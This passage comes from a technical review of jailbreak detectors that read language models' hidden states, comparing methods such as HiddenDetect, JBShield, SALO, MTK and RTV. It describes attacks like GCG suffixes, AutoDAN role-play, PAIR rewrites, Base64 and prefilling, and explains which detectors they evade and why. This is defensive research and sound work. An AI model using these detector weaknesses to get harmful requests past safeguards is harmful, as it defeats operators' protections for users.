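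The refusal vector r has a 1 for each token on the list and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. For layer l, HiddenDetect takes the last token's hidden state $h_l$, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W and computes

$$F_l = \cos(W h_l,\, r).$$

A high $F_l$ means that the listed words score highly compared with the rest of the vocabulary.

Only some of the 20 entries in the published list are words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". About half are words such as "dangerous", "illegal", "criminal" and "deadly". HiddenDetect's refusal vector therefore mixes refusal with harm, which Zhao and colleagues separated. This may help HiddenDetect detect jailbreaks that suppress only the refusal.

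Jiang and colleagues choose the layers using six unsafe and six safe prompts. At each layer, they subtract the average $F_l$ of the safe prompts from that of the unsafe ones, then find the first and last layers where this gap is larger than at the model's final layer. HiddenDetect uses the range between them, which is layers 16 to 29 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.6. A prompt's score is the area under the curve of $F_l$ across this range, and HiddenDetect flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

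HiddenDetect involves no training, but fitting it takes a handful of attack examples. Its unsafe prompts include one jailbreak that tells the model to play a chatbot that ignores all rules, and others that put the harmful request into an image.

Jiang and colleagues also tracked the refusal signal through the layers. Direct harmful requests produced a strong signal in early layers. In jailbreaks the signal was weaker and peaked in later layers, and adding generated images delayed it further. These results suggest that jailbreaks often don't remove the signal, so a detector that covers a range of layers may still find it.

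The table gives AUROC on four test sets, with GradSafe on LLaVA for comparison. FigTxt and FigImg are text and image attacks from FigStep, which asks the model to fill in the steps of a harmful list.

| | HiddenDetect on LLaVA | HiddenDetect on CogVLM | HiddenDetect on Qwen-VL | GradSafe on LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (text) | 0.868 | 0.834 | 0.762 | 0.714 |
| FigTxt (text) | 0.976 | 0.962 | 0.866 | 0.831 |
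| MM-SafetyBench (images) | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.910 | 0.889 |
| FigImg (images) | 0.846 | 0.823 | 0.764 | 0.760 |

Gradient Cuff averaged 0.791 on LLaVA, against 0.922 for HiddenDetect.

The near-perfect scores on MM-SafetyBench are weaker evidence than they seem, because a detector could partly separate the unsafe prompts from the harmless ones by format. Many of the unsafe images have harmful text written on them, while the harmless prompts come from MM-Vet, a general test of visual skills such as recognising objects and reading text. Some of the six unsafe prompts used to choose the layers also have the same format as the attacks. FigTxt is a fairer test because half of its 300 harmless questions copy the attacks' step-by-step style, and HiddenDetect still scored 0.976 on LLaVA. XSTest is also fairer because its safe and unsafe questions share vocabulary. HiddenDetect scored lower there,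 which suggests that words such as "deadly" still cause false alarms.

Detection depends heavily on which layers are used. In a separate test on FigImg, AUROC was 0.830 with the selected layers, 0.640 with all layers and 0.502, about chance, with only the unselected layers. When Jiang and colleagues increased LLaVA's weights in layers 16 to 29 by 10%, the number of harmless prompts with alarming words that it refused rose from 33 to 47. This suggests that these layers help produce refusals as well as reflect them.

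### JBShield: one direction for harm and one for the disguise

HiddenDetect gives each prompt one score, while *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gives it two. The first uses a "toxic" direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the second uses a "jailbreak" direction that separates jailbreak prompts from plain harmful ones. JBShield flags a prompt only if it scores highly on both. A plain harmful request should activate only the toxic direction, so JBShield lets it through and relies on the model to refuse it.

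To find the toxic direction, JBShield pairs harmful and harmless prompts at random and, in each pair, subtracts one prompt's last-token hidden state from the other's. It stacks the differences into a matrix and uses singular value decomposition to find the direction that best accounts for them. This direction would match the difference of means if all the differences were identical. The same procedure with jailbreak and plain harmful prompts gives the jailbreak direction. For each direction, JBShield uses the layer where the two groups' hidden states are least alike.

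For a new prompt with hidden state e at the relevant layer, the method reduces to two cosine similarities:

$$s_{\text{toxic}} = \cos(e - \bar e_{\text{harmless}},\, v_{\text{toxic}}), \qquad s_{\text{jailbreak}} = \cos(e - \bar e_{\text{harmful}},\, v_{\text{jailbreak}}).$$

Each $\bar e$ is an average over calibration prompts, and each v is one of the directions. The thresholds are the values that maximize the detection rate minus the false-positive rate on the calibration data, so the operator doesn't set a target false-positive rate.

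Calibration takes 30 harmless, 30 harmful and 30 jailbreak prompts for each attack. The number of examples affects detection of some attacks. On Mistral 7B, the F1 score for PAIR rose from 0.18 with ten examples of each kind to 0.84 with 20 and 0.86 with 30, then fell to 0.80 with 50.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the vocabulary tokens closest to each direction. On Mistral, the toxic direction from plain harmful prompts matched "caution" and "warning". The jailbreak direction matched "sure" and "yes" for PAIR, "character" and "persona" for AutoDAN, and "decode" for Base64. For Puzzler, an attack that only hints at the harmful request, it matched fragments with no clear meaning. The jailbreak direction therefore seems to mostly encode how a particular attack disguises the request, which would explain why each attack needs its own examples.

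The main experiment covered nine attacks on five models: Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Vicuna. JBShield averaged 0.95 accuracy and a 0.94 F1 score, compared with 0.62 and 0.75 for Llama Guard. JBShield's average F1 was lowest, at around 0.9, for PAIR, Puzzler and jailbreaks collected from the internet. GradSafe caught 97% of GCG prompts on Llama 2 but none of the Base64 or Zulu prompts, which supports the suspicion that it misses some successful disguises completely.

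JBShield's false-positive rate is unclear from the published figures. Zhang and colleagues describe test sets with equal numbers of harmless and jailbreak prompts, where a detector that flags nothing would have an accuracy of 0.50. Yet several competing detectors score 0.00, so "accuracy" there seems to mean the share of jailbreak prompts detected. For Puzzler on the larger Vicuna, JBShield has an accuracy of 1.00 and an F1 score of 0.75. If accuracy has the same meaning here and the test set was balanced, JBShield wrongly flagged about two thirds of the harmless prompts. If the set contained few Puzzler prompts, the false-positive rate could be very low.

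In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the harmful request in each of 850 AutoDAN prompts with a harmless one. JBShield should let these through, because it is meant to flag only prompts that are both harmful and disguised. It wrongly flagged 3% of them on Llama 2, 7% on Llama 3 and 9% on the smaller Vicuna, but 81% on both Mistral and the larger Vicuna. The toxic direction evidently responds to the content of the request on the first three models, while on the other two the role-play template is usually enough to activate it.

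JBShield found that jailbreaks still activate the signal that separates harmful from harmless prompts, whereas Arditi and colleagues found that a jailbreak suffix suppressed it. Both measured the signal near the end of the prompt. The template explains part of JBShield's result on two models. On the others, the most likely explanation is that most attacks weaken the signal without removing it, as Jiang and colleagues also observed.

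An operator doesn't know in advance which attack will arrive, and running nine calibrated versions of JBShield side by side would produce more false alarms than running one. If each had a false-positive rate of 5% and their errors were independent, 37% of harmless prompts would trigger at least one version. The true figure would be lower, because all the versions share the toxic test. Calibrating on one attack might be enough in some cases, since on Mistral the detector's accuracy usually stayed above 0.84 on attacks not used for calibration.

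When JBShield flags a prompt, it can also add some of the toxic direction to the model's hidden states and subtract some of the jailbreak direction, so that the model generates a refusal itself. This reduced the average attack success rate across the five models from 61% to 2%.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier can use any pattern in the hidden states that separates its training examples. Hidden State Filter (*HSF*; Qian and colleagues, 2024) was an early detector of this type. It takes the model's last-layer hidden states for up to eight tokens at the end of the prompt, joins them into one vector and passes it to a small neural network.

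Before building the filter, Qian and colleagues checked whether hidden states at the last layer differ between harmful and harmless requests. They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and had GPT-3.5 write harmless counterparts of similar length, so length could not explain a difference. The two groups separated clearly in Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral, but not in an uncensored version of WizardLM. In Llama 2, prompts from six jailbreak attacks lay closer to the harmful group than to the harmless one.

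Qian and colleagues trained HSF, which needs a separate filter for each model, on 6,000 harmful prompts from two safety datasets and 6,000 ordinary instructions from Dolly. Most models needed no jailbreak examples, but Mistral has weaker safety training, so they added a sample of prompts wrapped in jailbreak templates. They wrapped both harmful and harmless prompts, which keeps the filter from treating the template itself as proof of an attack. They report that HSF greatly reduced the success of the six attacks with few false alarms.

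The last layer may not be the best choice, because HiddenDetect found the largest gap between safe and unsafe prompts in the middle layers. However, HiddenDetect tested only vision-language models and used a fixed word list. A trained classifier may find information in the last layer that a word list misses.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, examine every layer separately and include the outputs of the attention step as well as the hidden states. For each layer, they stack the vectors of N prompts, each with T tokens and d entries per token, into a three-dimensional block of numbers. They then approximate the block X as a sum of R simple patterns:

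$$X \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r \circ b_r \circ c_r.$$

In each pattern, the vector $a_r$ has one number per prompt, $b_r$ one per token position and $c_r$ one per entry of the hidden state. The symbol ∘ multiplies every combination of entries from the three vectors. A prompt's R entries in $a_1, \dots, a_R$ measure how strongly it shows each pattern. A small classifier learns from these R numbers to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts, so the method needs labelled examples of both.

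Kadali and Papalexakis report that jailbreak and harmless prompts form separate groups in all eight models. Three are base models with no chat or safety training, three are trained to follow instructions, and one is Mamba, which doesn't use attention. The eighth is an "abliterated" Llama 3.1 8B, a version with its safety mechanisms removed.

A base model has never learned to refuse, so that separation can't come from a refusal signal. It could come from the harmful subject matter or from the unusual style of jailbreak prompts, which a classifier trained on jailbreaks and ordinary requests could also learn. Testing the classifier on harmless prompts in jailbreak templates, like those in the JBShield experiment, would help distinguish these explanations.

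Kadali and Papalexakis also used the classifiers to intervene, skipping the layers of the abliterated Llama where a prompt looked most like a jailbreak. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. They chose this model so that its own refusals couldn't account for the improvement. The 78% is a blocking rate, not a detection rate, and disrupting 6% of harmless prompts would be a substantial drawback in ordinary use.

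## Does following the signal across layers work better?

Most hidden-state detectors measure a signal at one layer, or add it up over several, and an attack that suppresses the signal in that measurement evades them. Three detectors from 2026 are instead based on the hypothesis that a jailbreak prompt may look harmless at one layer, but not when its hidden states are followed through all the layers.

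Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that a jailbreak's hidden states should move from the harmful group towards the harmless group as they pass through the layers. An attacker builds a jailbreak from a harmful request, so its content resembles other harmful prompts, yet the model answers it as if it were harmless. They also argue that checking a fixed layer is unreliable, because the layers that best indicate harm differ between models and even between prompts.

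### Where a refusal takes shape

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the layers and tokens at which a model builds up a refusal. They used causal tracing, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another and checks whether the output changes.

1. Write two prompts that differ in one word, such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?".
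2. Run the harmful prompt and store its hidden states.
3. Run the harmless prompt, but replace one token's hidden states at three consecutive layers with the stored ones.
4. Check whether the model now refuses to explain how to make a cake.
5. Repeat for every token and every group of three layers.

On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, copying the states of "How to make a" had no effect. This was a check on the method, because information flows only forwards and those states are identical in both runs. Copying the states of "bomb" caused refusals from the early layers on, which is also unsurprising because it is nearly the same as swapping the word. Copying the early-layer states of the question mark after "bomb" had almost no effect, but copying its middle-layer states caused refusals very reliably. The effect then weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one.

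The same pattern appeared across 40 pairs of prompts. Copying a token's states worked at deeper layers the further the token was from the harmful word. In another test with 160 pairs, Hu, Wang and colleagues compared copying the states of the token after the harmful word with copying those of the prompt's last token. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, copying the earlier token's states made the model refuse more than 60% of the time at the best layers, compared with about 30% for the last token.

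They conclude that detectors relying on the last token read a weakened signal. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because a hidden state can have a larger effect on the answer without containing a clearer signal. A state in the middle of the prompt can influence every token after it. The last token's state mainly affects how the answer begins, and the rest of the prompt is still about cake. In some runs the model began with "I'm", as in "I'm sorry", but went on to say it was happy to help. The experiment does show that the middle of a prompt can contain enough information to trigger a refusal.

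### Why a suffix can't erase the earlier traces

Information in the model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. A GCG suffix comes after the harmful request, so the hidden states at the request's own tokens are exactly the same as they would be without the suffix. The suffix can only change states at later tokens, which fits the finding by Arditi and colleagues that a suffix suppressed the refusal direction at the last token.

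The argument also covers prefilling, where the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer for the model to continue. It doesn't cover AutoDAN prompts that set up a role-play before the request, because earlier text can change the hidden states of the tokens after it. PAIR rewrites the request, so the prompt may not contain the original tokens.

### SALO: scanning a block of hidden states

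Hu, Wang and colleagues built a detector on this idea called SALO (Sparse Activation Localization Operator) and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. SALO reads the hidden states of every token at 11 middle layers (10 to 20 in Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and 5 to 15 in Llama 3.1 8B).

The hidden states form a block with one row per layer and one column per token, and each cell holds a vector. SALO slides small filters over this block, as an image classifier does over pixels. Each filter covers three neighbouring layers and two, three or five neighbouring tokens, and computes a weighted sum of the numbers it covers. SALO takes each filter's highest value across the block and combines these values into a score between 0 and 1. A strong local signal can therefore raise the score even if the rest of a long prompt looks harmless.

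Hu, Wang and colleagues trained SALO on about 5,500 prompts from ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF. They removed prompts marked as jailbreaks, so SALO learned only from plain harmful and harmless prompts. They set the threshold to flag 10% of XSTest's safe prompts and used it for all attacks. The table compares SALO with a linear probe, a simpler trained classifier, at that threshold.

| | Qwen: probe | Qwen: SALO | Mistral: probe | Mistral: SALO | Llama: probe | Llama: SALO |
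|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful prompts | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 93.4% | 98.3% |
| Prefilling | 96.5% | 99.4% | 68.1% | 99.4% | 87.3% | 98.8% |
| GCG | 82.9% | 88.3% | 71.0% | 96.5% | 64.2% | 85.4% |
| AutoDAN | 99.2% | 98.8% | 32.0% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| AUROC on XSTest | 0.930 | 0.946 | 0.970 | 0.932 | 0.949 | 0.948 |

SALO's largest gains are on Mistral, where it caught nearly all AutoDAN prompts while the probe caught a third. On Qwen and Llama, the probe already caught about 99% of AutoDAN prompts, so SALO had almost no room to improve. SALO is also no better than the probe overall at separating XSTest's safe and unsafe questions. The paper reports in its text a lead over the probe of up to "75%" for GCG on Mistral, but the lead in its table is 25.5 percentage points.

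The GCG results also need care because many GCG prompts failed even without a detector, and a failed attack hasn't suppressed the refusal. On Llama, only 11.7% of the GCG prompts succeeded and SALO missed 14.6% of all of them, so it could have missed every successful attack. The evidence from Mistral is much stronger. There, 55.4% of the prompts succeeded and SALO missed only 3.5% of the total, so it must have caught at least 93% of the successful ones.

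Operators also need SALO least against GCG, because a perplexity filter caught every GCG prompt on all three models.

SALO still caught fewer GCG prompts than plain harmful ones, even though the request's hidden states are the same in both. Its score doesn't depend on those states alone. High values from some filters may count as evidence that a prompt is harmless, and a suffix can raise those values. The suffix can also change the hidden states of the formatting tokens that follow the request.

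Hu, Wang and colleagues tested whether a fixed direction would do as well by computing a difference of means from the same training prompts and layers. Read at the last token, this direction caught 0.4% of GCG prompts on Llama and none on Qwen, which agrees with the idea that the suffix suppresses the final signal. But this version also caught only 13% of plain harmful prompts on Llama and 50% on Qwen, so it was a weak detector even without the suffix. Latent Guard and JBShield, which use similar directions, did far better in their own tests.

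Hu, Wang and colleagues warn that SALO may miss Base64 requests if the model doesn't decode them, because the model then never produces the trace that SALO looks for. They suggest decoding such text before it reaches the detector.

### MTK: the company a prompt keeps

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues published in June 2026, describes a prompt by its neighbours among 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. It needs no jailbreak examples. A quarter of the harmless prompts sound malicious, so that alarming words alone don't make a prompt look unusual.

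At each layer, MTK takes the hidden state of the prompt's last token and sorts all 1,600 reference prompts by their distance from it. It then records how far down the list the nearest harmless one appears:

$$r_\ell(x) = \min\{k : \text{the } k\text{-th nearest reference at layer } \ell \text{ is harmless}\}.$$

The rank is 1 if the closest reference prompt is harmless, and 6 if the five closest are harmful and the sixth is harmless. Ranks can be compared across layers, even though distances have different scales at different layers.

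Suppose a model has four layers and the reference bank has three harmless and three harmful prompts. At layer 3, the harmful references lie at distances 2, 3 and 4 from a new jailbreak prompt, and the harmless ones at 5, 6 and 9. The nearest harmless reference is the fourth closest of the six, so the rank is 4. The table adds made-up ranks for the other layers and for two more prompts.

| New prompt | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
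|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Jailbreak prompt | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Plain harmful request | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A detector that used only layer 4 couldn't distinguish the jailbreak from the harmless request, since both have a rank of 1 there, but the middle layers separate them. MTK uses the average rank of the ten nearest harmless references, so a single odd neighbour affects the result less. In the example, averaging over the nearest two would give (4 + 5) / 2 = 4.5 at layer 3.

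The last step is an isolation forest, an algorithm that finds unusual data points. It builds many random decision trees from the rank sequences of harmless prompts. Each tree repeatedly splits the sequences by whether their rank at some layer is above a random cut-off. Unusual sequences end up alone after only a few splits. The jailbreak in the example would usually land on the nearly empty side of any cut at layers 2 or 3, so it would get a high anomaly score. MTK flags prompts that score above a threshold set on harmless prompts. Plain harmful requests also have unusual sequences, so MTK should flag them too.

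In real models, AutoDAN prompts followed a path much like the one in the example. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found little separation in the first ten layers. The jailbreaks were closer to harmful references from about layer 16 to layer 20, and drifted towards harmless ones after about layer 22.

### How well MTK detects ordinary attacks

On Llama 2 7B, MTK's AUROC averaged 0.940 over ten attacks and varied little between them, from 0.922 for prompts in Zulu to 0.961 for SAA, which combines a hand-written template with a random search for a suffix. The table gives averages over the same ten attacks on four models. SelfDefend asks GPT-3.5 whether the prompt is harmful, and is the only detector in the table that doesn't inspect the protected model.

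| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.940 | 0.944 | 0.953 | 0.923 |
| SelfDefend | 0.848 | 0.837 | 0.848 | 0.855 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.776 | 0.584 | 0.789 | 0.895 |
| GradSafe | 0.813 | 0.632 | 0.473 | 0.380 |
| Gradient Cuff | 0.647 | 0.432 | 0.600 | 0.668 |

MTK is impressively consistent, but the comparison probably overstates its lead over HiddenDetect. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran HiddenDetect with layers 16 to 29, its range for LLaVA, on every model instead of choosing layers for each one. On Vicuna, where that range happened to work well, MTK led by only 0.028.

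Gradient Cuff is also hard to summarise in one AUROC. If the score was the gradient norm alone, a jailbreak that the model refused every time would count as harmless, even though the method's first step would have blocked it. That could explain why its average AUROC on Llama 3 is below chance.

MTK's reference prompts and test prompts also overlap somewhat. The paper's list of harmful references includes prompts from AdvBench, and all the test jailbreaks started as AdvBench requests, although the paper says that the references and test prompts come from different datasets. This could make the jailbreaks look closer to the harmful references than they would in practice. A separate test suggests that the problem is limited. With harmful references from PKU-SafeRLHF only, AUROC on Llama 2 was between 0.818 and 0.929, depending on the source of the harmless references.

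MTK's performance depends on its settings more than the paper suggests. Averaged over three attacks, AUROC was 0.938 with 800 references of each kind, 0.838 with 200 and 0.906 with 1,600. Replacing the isolation forest with two other standard outlier detectors gave 0.878 and 0.814. The published settings were the best of those tested, so MTK might do somewhat worse on new attacks.

MTK would also be much less useful than its AUROC suggests to an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms. Against GCG, it caught 93% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. HiddenDetect caught 83%, 52% and 3% at the same rates. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, about one in six of the prompts MTK flags at the 0.1% rate would be a real attack. This estimate is rough because the test used only 500 harmless prompts, and 0.1% of 500 is half a prompt.

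MTK also works on models that accept images, once the reference bank includes images. Averaged over three collections of image attacks, its AUROC was 0.940 on LLaVA and 0.924 on Qwen-VL, compared with 0.928 and 0.878 for HiddenDetect. On LLaVA, HiddenDetect's single total over a range of layers did nearly as well on average as MTK's full sequence, and it did better on one of the three collections, MM-SafetyBench.

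### RTV: flagging what resembles neither group

In *Revisiting JBShield* (May 2026), Derya and Sunar introduced Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) after finding an attack that evades JBShield. RTV uses one refusal direction, again a difference of means, at each of three layers of Llama 3 8B (18, 25 and the last, 32). At each layer, it measures the cosine similarity between that direction and the hidden states of the prompt's last five tokens. This gives 15 numbers, which Derya and Sunar call a fingerprint.

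RTV doesn't simply flag fingerprints with a low refusal signal. It learns what is normal for two groups, using 100 harmless prompts and 100 plain harmful ones, and measures a new prompt's Mahalanobis distance from each. Mahalanobis distance is a distance from a group's average that takes into account how much each number usually varies and which numbers usually vary together:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu)}.$$

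Here f(x) is the prompt's fingerprint and μ is the group's average fingerprint. The matrix Σ contains the variance of each of the 15 numbers and the covariance of each pair.

For example, suppose a detector uses one number from an early layer and one from a late layer. Among harmless prompts, each number has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. One new prompt is 0.2 above the harmless average at both layers. Another is 0.2 above it at the early layer and 0.2 below it at the late layer. Both prompts are equally far from the average by ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9, because the second prompt breaks the usual relation between the layers.

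RTV's score is the smaller of the distances to the two groups:

$$M(x) = \min\big(d_{\text{harmless}}(x),\, d_{\text{harmful}}(x)\big).$$

RTV flags a prompt if M exceeds a threshold, which was 4.71 in one test. A prompt close to either group passes, so RTV deliberately lets plain harmful requests through and leaves the model to refuse them. Its false-positive rate therefore counts both the harmless and the plain harmful prompts it flags. In that test, it flagged 7% of harmless prompts and 3% of plain harmful ones, for a combined rate of 5%. The 7% is the right figure for comparing RTV with other detectors.

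RTV misses jailbreaks whose fingerprints look like those of plain harmful requests, so these succeed whenever the model answers them. It also misses jailbreaks that look harmless at all three layers.

### RTV and JBShield by attack

Derya and Sunar tested RTV on 50 prompts from each of nine attacks. DrAttack splits a request into pieces that the model has to put back together. The table gives the share of attacks detected on Llama 3 8B.

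| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from the internet | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| SAA | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AutoDAN | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| PAIR | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| DrAttack | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Puzzler | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Zulu | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Base64 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

RTV averages 0.90 and JBShield averages 0.95. JBShield takes each of its two readings at a single layer and still does clearly better on AutoDAN, PAIR and GCG. RTV is slightly ahead on five attacks, but a difference of 0.01 to 0.05 means little with 50 prompts. JBShield's values also include 0.91 and 0.99, which no whole number of prompts out of 50 would give, so the two columns probably don't come from the same count.

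The comparison favours JBShield in one respect, because the table assumes that the operator has calibrated it with examples of the incoming attack. RTV uses one calibration for all nine attacks, with no examples of any of them. An operator who has examples of the attack they face should probably prefer JBShield. RTV is more useful against an attack that nobody has collected yet, provided it leaves an unusual fingerprint.

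RTV learned what harmless prompts look like from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions in English, so it may have scored perfectly on Zulu and Base64 jailbreaks just because they look unusual. It might flag harmless prompts in Zulu or Base64 too, but Derya and Sunar didn't test any. MTK's isolation forest also flags whatever differs from its harmless examples, so the same doubt applies to its result on Zulu.

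RTV has weak results on PAIR and AutoDAN, whose readable prose can resemble an ordinary request. MTK also reads hidden states, but its AUROC on the same model was 0.940 for PAIR and 0.961 for AutoDAN. This casts doubt on Derya and Sunar's suggestion that PAIR is a basic problem for every detector that reads hidden states. A more likely explanation is that RTV keeps only the part of each hidden state that lies along the refusal direction, while MTK compares whole hidden states and can use differences that RTV discards.

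### Is it the path, or just more readings?

None of the three papers compares its detector with the other two. Their results on the two attacks that all three test have little in common.

| | SALO | MTK | RTV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B |
| Harmless test prompts | XSTest | ToxicChat and OR-Bench | Alpaca |
| Measure | Detection at 10% FPR | AUROC | Detection at 5% FPR |
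| GCG | 85.4% | 0.981 | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 0.961 | 72% |

The ablations are more informative about the hypothesis, because each changes one detector and keeps the test the same. On the attack that Derya and Sunar designed against JBShield, RTV's AUROC was 0.992 with layer 18 alone and 0.995 with all three layers. Adding tokens helped more, raising AUROC from 0.976 with only the last token to 0.995 with the last five. But this attack suppresses the refusal signal at particular layers, including layer 18 in its main version, so layer 18 may be unusually informative about it. Derya and Sunar didn't repeat the ablation on PAIR or AutoDAN, where RTV has the most room to improve.

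SALO's results are similar. Hu, Wang and colleagues replaced its filters with ones that read a single token at a single layer, so the filters could no longer capture how the signal changes from one layer to the next. On Llama, GCG detection fell from 85.4% to 80.0%, still well above the probe's 64.2%. AutoDAN detection fell from 100% to 98%, and detection of plain harmful prompts and prefilling rose slightly. Most of SALO's advantage over the probe therefore doesn't depend on combining neighbouring layers and tokens.

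Keeping each filter's highest value mattered much more. When SALO averaged each filter's values over the whole block instead, it caught none of the AutoDAN prompts, evidently because a short trace of harm disappears in the average of a long prompt. This supports the claim that the signal is local, but not the claim that its path across layers matters.

MTK and RTV don't use the order of the layers, despite the word "trajectory" in both names. An isolation forest treats the rank at each layer as a separate measurement, and Mahalanobis distance accounts for how measurements vary together. Both detectors flag unusual combinations of measurements, so they would work exactly as before if someone shuffled the layers in the same way for every prompt.

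The two papers also describe different paths. In MTK's data, AutoDAN prompts moved towards harmless prompts in the deep layers. In RTV's data, the attack on JBShield lay between harmless and harmful prompts at layer 18 and moved towards the harmful ones by layer 32. The attacks and measurement methods differ, so both observations can be correct, but they give no reason to expect all jailbreaks to follow the same path.

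Better evidence supports reading more than a few layers. MTK worked better with the deep half of the layers than with the shallow half, and best with all of them. For SALO on Qwen, narrowing the window from 11 layers to six lowered AUROC on XSTest from 0.946 to 0.860, though GCG detection fell only from 88.3% to 86.0%. But HiddenDetect, which adds up its readings, did much worse with all layers than with a selected range. The benefit seems to depend on keeping the readings separate, so that a strong signal at a few layers doesn't get lost among the others.

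## Do the signals hold on prompts unlike those used to build the detector?

Developers build and test most of these detectors on a handful of public prompt collections. In use, a detector can miss attacks that differ from those examples and flag harmless prompts that sound dangerous or have an unfamiliar format. Changing the detection threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so it can't fix both.

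Probes are the most at risk of failing on unfamiliar prompts, because they train on labelled prompts and can learn a dataset's style instead of what makes a prompt harmful. Gradient Cuff uses no attack prompts and GradSafe uses two, so they have little attack data to overfit. Their thresholds can still fail on new prompts, as GradSafe's did on real conversations.

### Probes that fail on a new dataset

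In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes on prompts from collections not used in training. They used seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were support vector machines trained to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the last token's hidden state at the last layer. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions.

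Every probe was at least 98.8% accurate on held-back prompts from the same collections. The researchers then tested the probes on two new collections of harmful prompts, HarmBench and AdvBench, and a new collection of harmless ones, Dolly. The table gives the share of prompts flagged for three of the models.

| Model | Harmful training prompts | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) | Dolly (harmless) |
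|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | BeaverTailsEval | 21.0% | 36.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 2.5% | 6.9% | 5.2% |

The paper summarises the drop in accuracy as 15 to 99 percentage points, but its full results show a drop of 56 to 99 points on the harmful collections and only 4 to 21 points on Dolly. The probes failed mostly by classifying harmful prompts as harmless.

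A badly placed threshold can't fully explain this. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench, so flagging prompts at random would have worked better. One plausible explanation is that the probe learned to tell questions from instructions. The harmful training prompts are mostly questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of instructions. Such a probe would score almost perfectly on familiar data but miss the new harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench.

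The probes also don't seem to rely on anything that safety training added to the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe detected 46.7% of AdvBench prompts on the base model and 41.7% on the chat model. A probe that relied on a refusal signal should have done clearly better on the chat model.

All of the harmful test prompts were undisguised, and a chat model would refuse most of them without a detector, so these misses do little practical damage. But a probe that fails to detect undisguised harmful requests from a new source is unlikely to detect disguised ones.

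### What the probes had learned

Wang and colleagues ran several controlled tests to find out what the probes used. They began with a Naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases. On data like its training data, it was 84% to 100% accurate, usually above 95%. The collections therefore differ so much in wording that high accuracy on them is no evidence that a probe recognises harm. But the test doesn't show which features the probes used.

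In the next test, GPT-4o replaced the dangerous words in each harmful prompt with innocent ones but kept the prompt's form, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the cleaned prompts, though they were now harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned prompts without changing their meaning, most of the false alarms disappeared. The table gives the share of these harmless prompts flagged by probes trained with Alpaca.

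| Model | AdvBench, cleaned | AdvBench, cleaned and rephrased | HarmBench, cleaned | HarmBench, cleaned and rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

This is strong evidence that the probes relied on cues in how a request was phrased, which Wang and colleagues call "instructional patterns". They also concluded that the probes depend on trigger words, because the probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts.

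The evidence doesn't rule out that probes partly detect harm. The harmless training prompts were ordinary requests, so the probe had no examples of harmless prompts phrased like those in AdvBench. The published results also don't compare the scores of the original and cleaned prompts. If the originals scored consistently higher, the probe's scores would still partly reflect harm, and better training examples might improve its detection.

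The tests also have weaknesses. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sound like the original words, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example, so some cleaned prompts may be odd enough to look suspicious. The rephrased versions may have passed partly because GPT-4o's text resembles Alpaca, which another language model wrote.

Wang and colleagues also plotted the hidden states in two dimensions and found that the harmful and cleaned prompts overlapped. This is weak evidence because they used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most, and harm could lie along a direction with less variation.

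### Leaving out one dataset at a time

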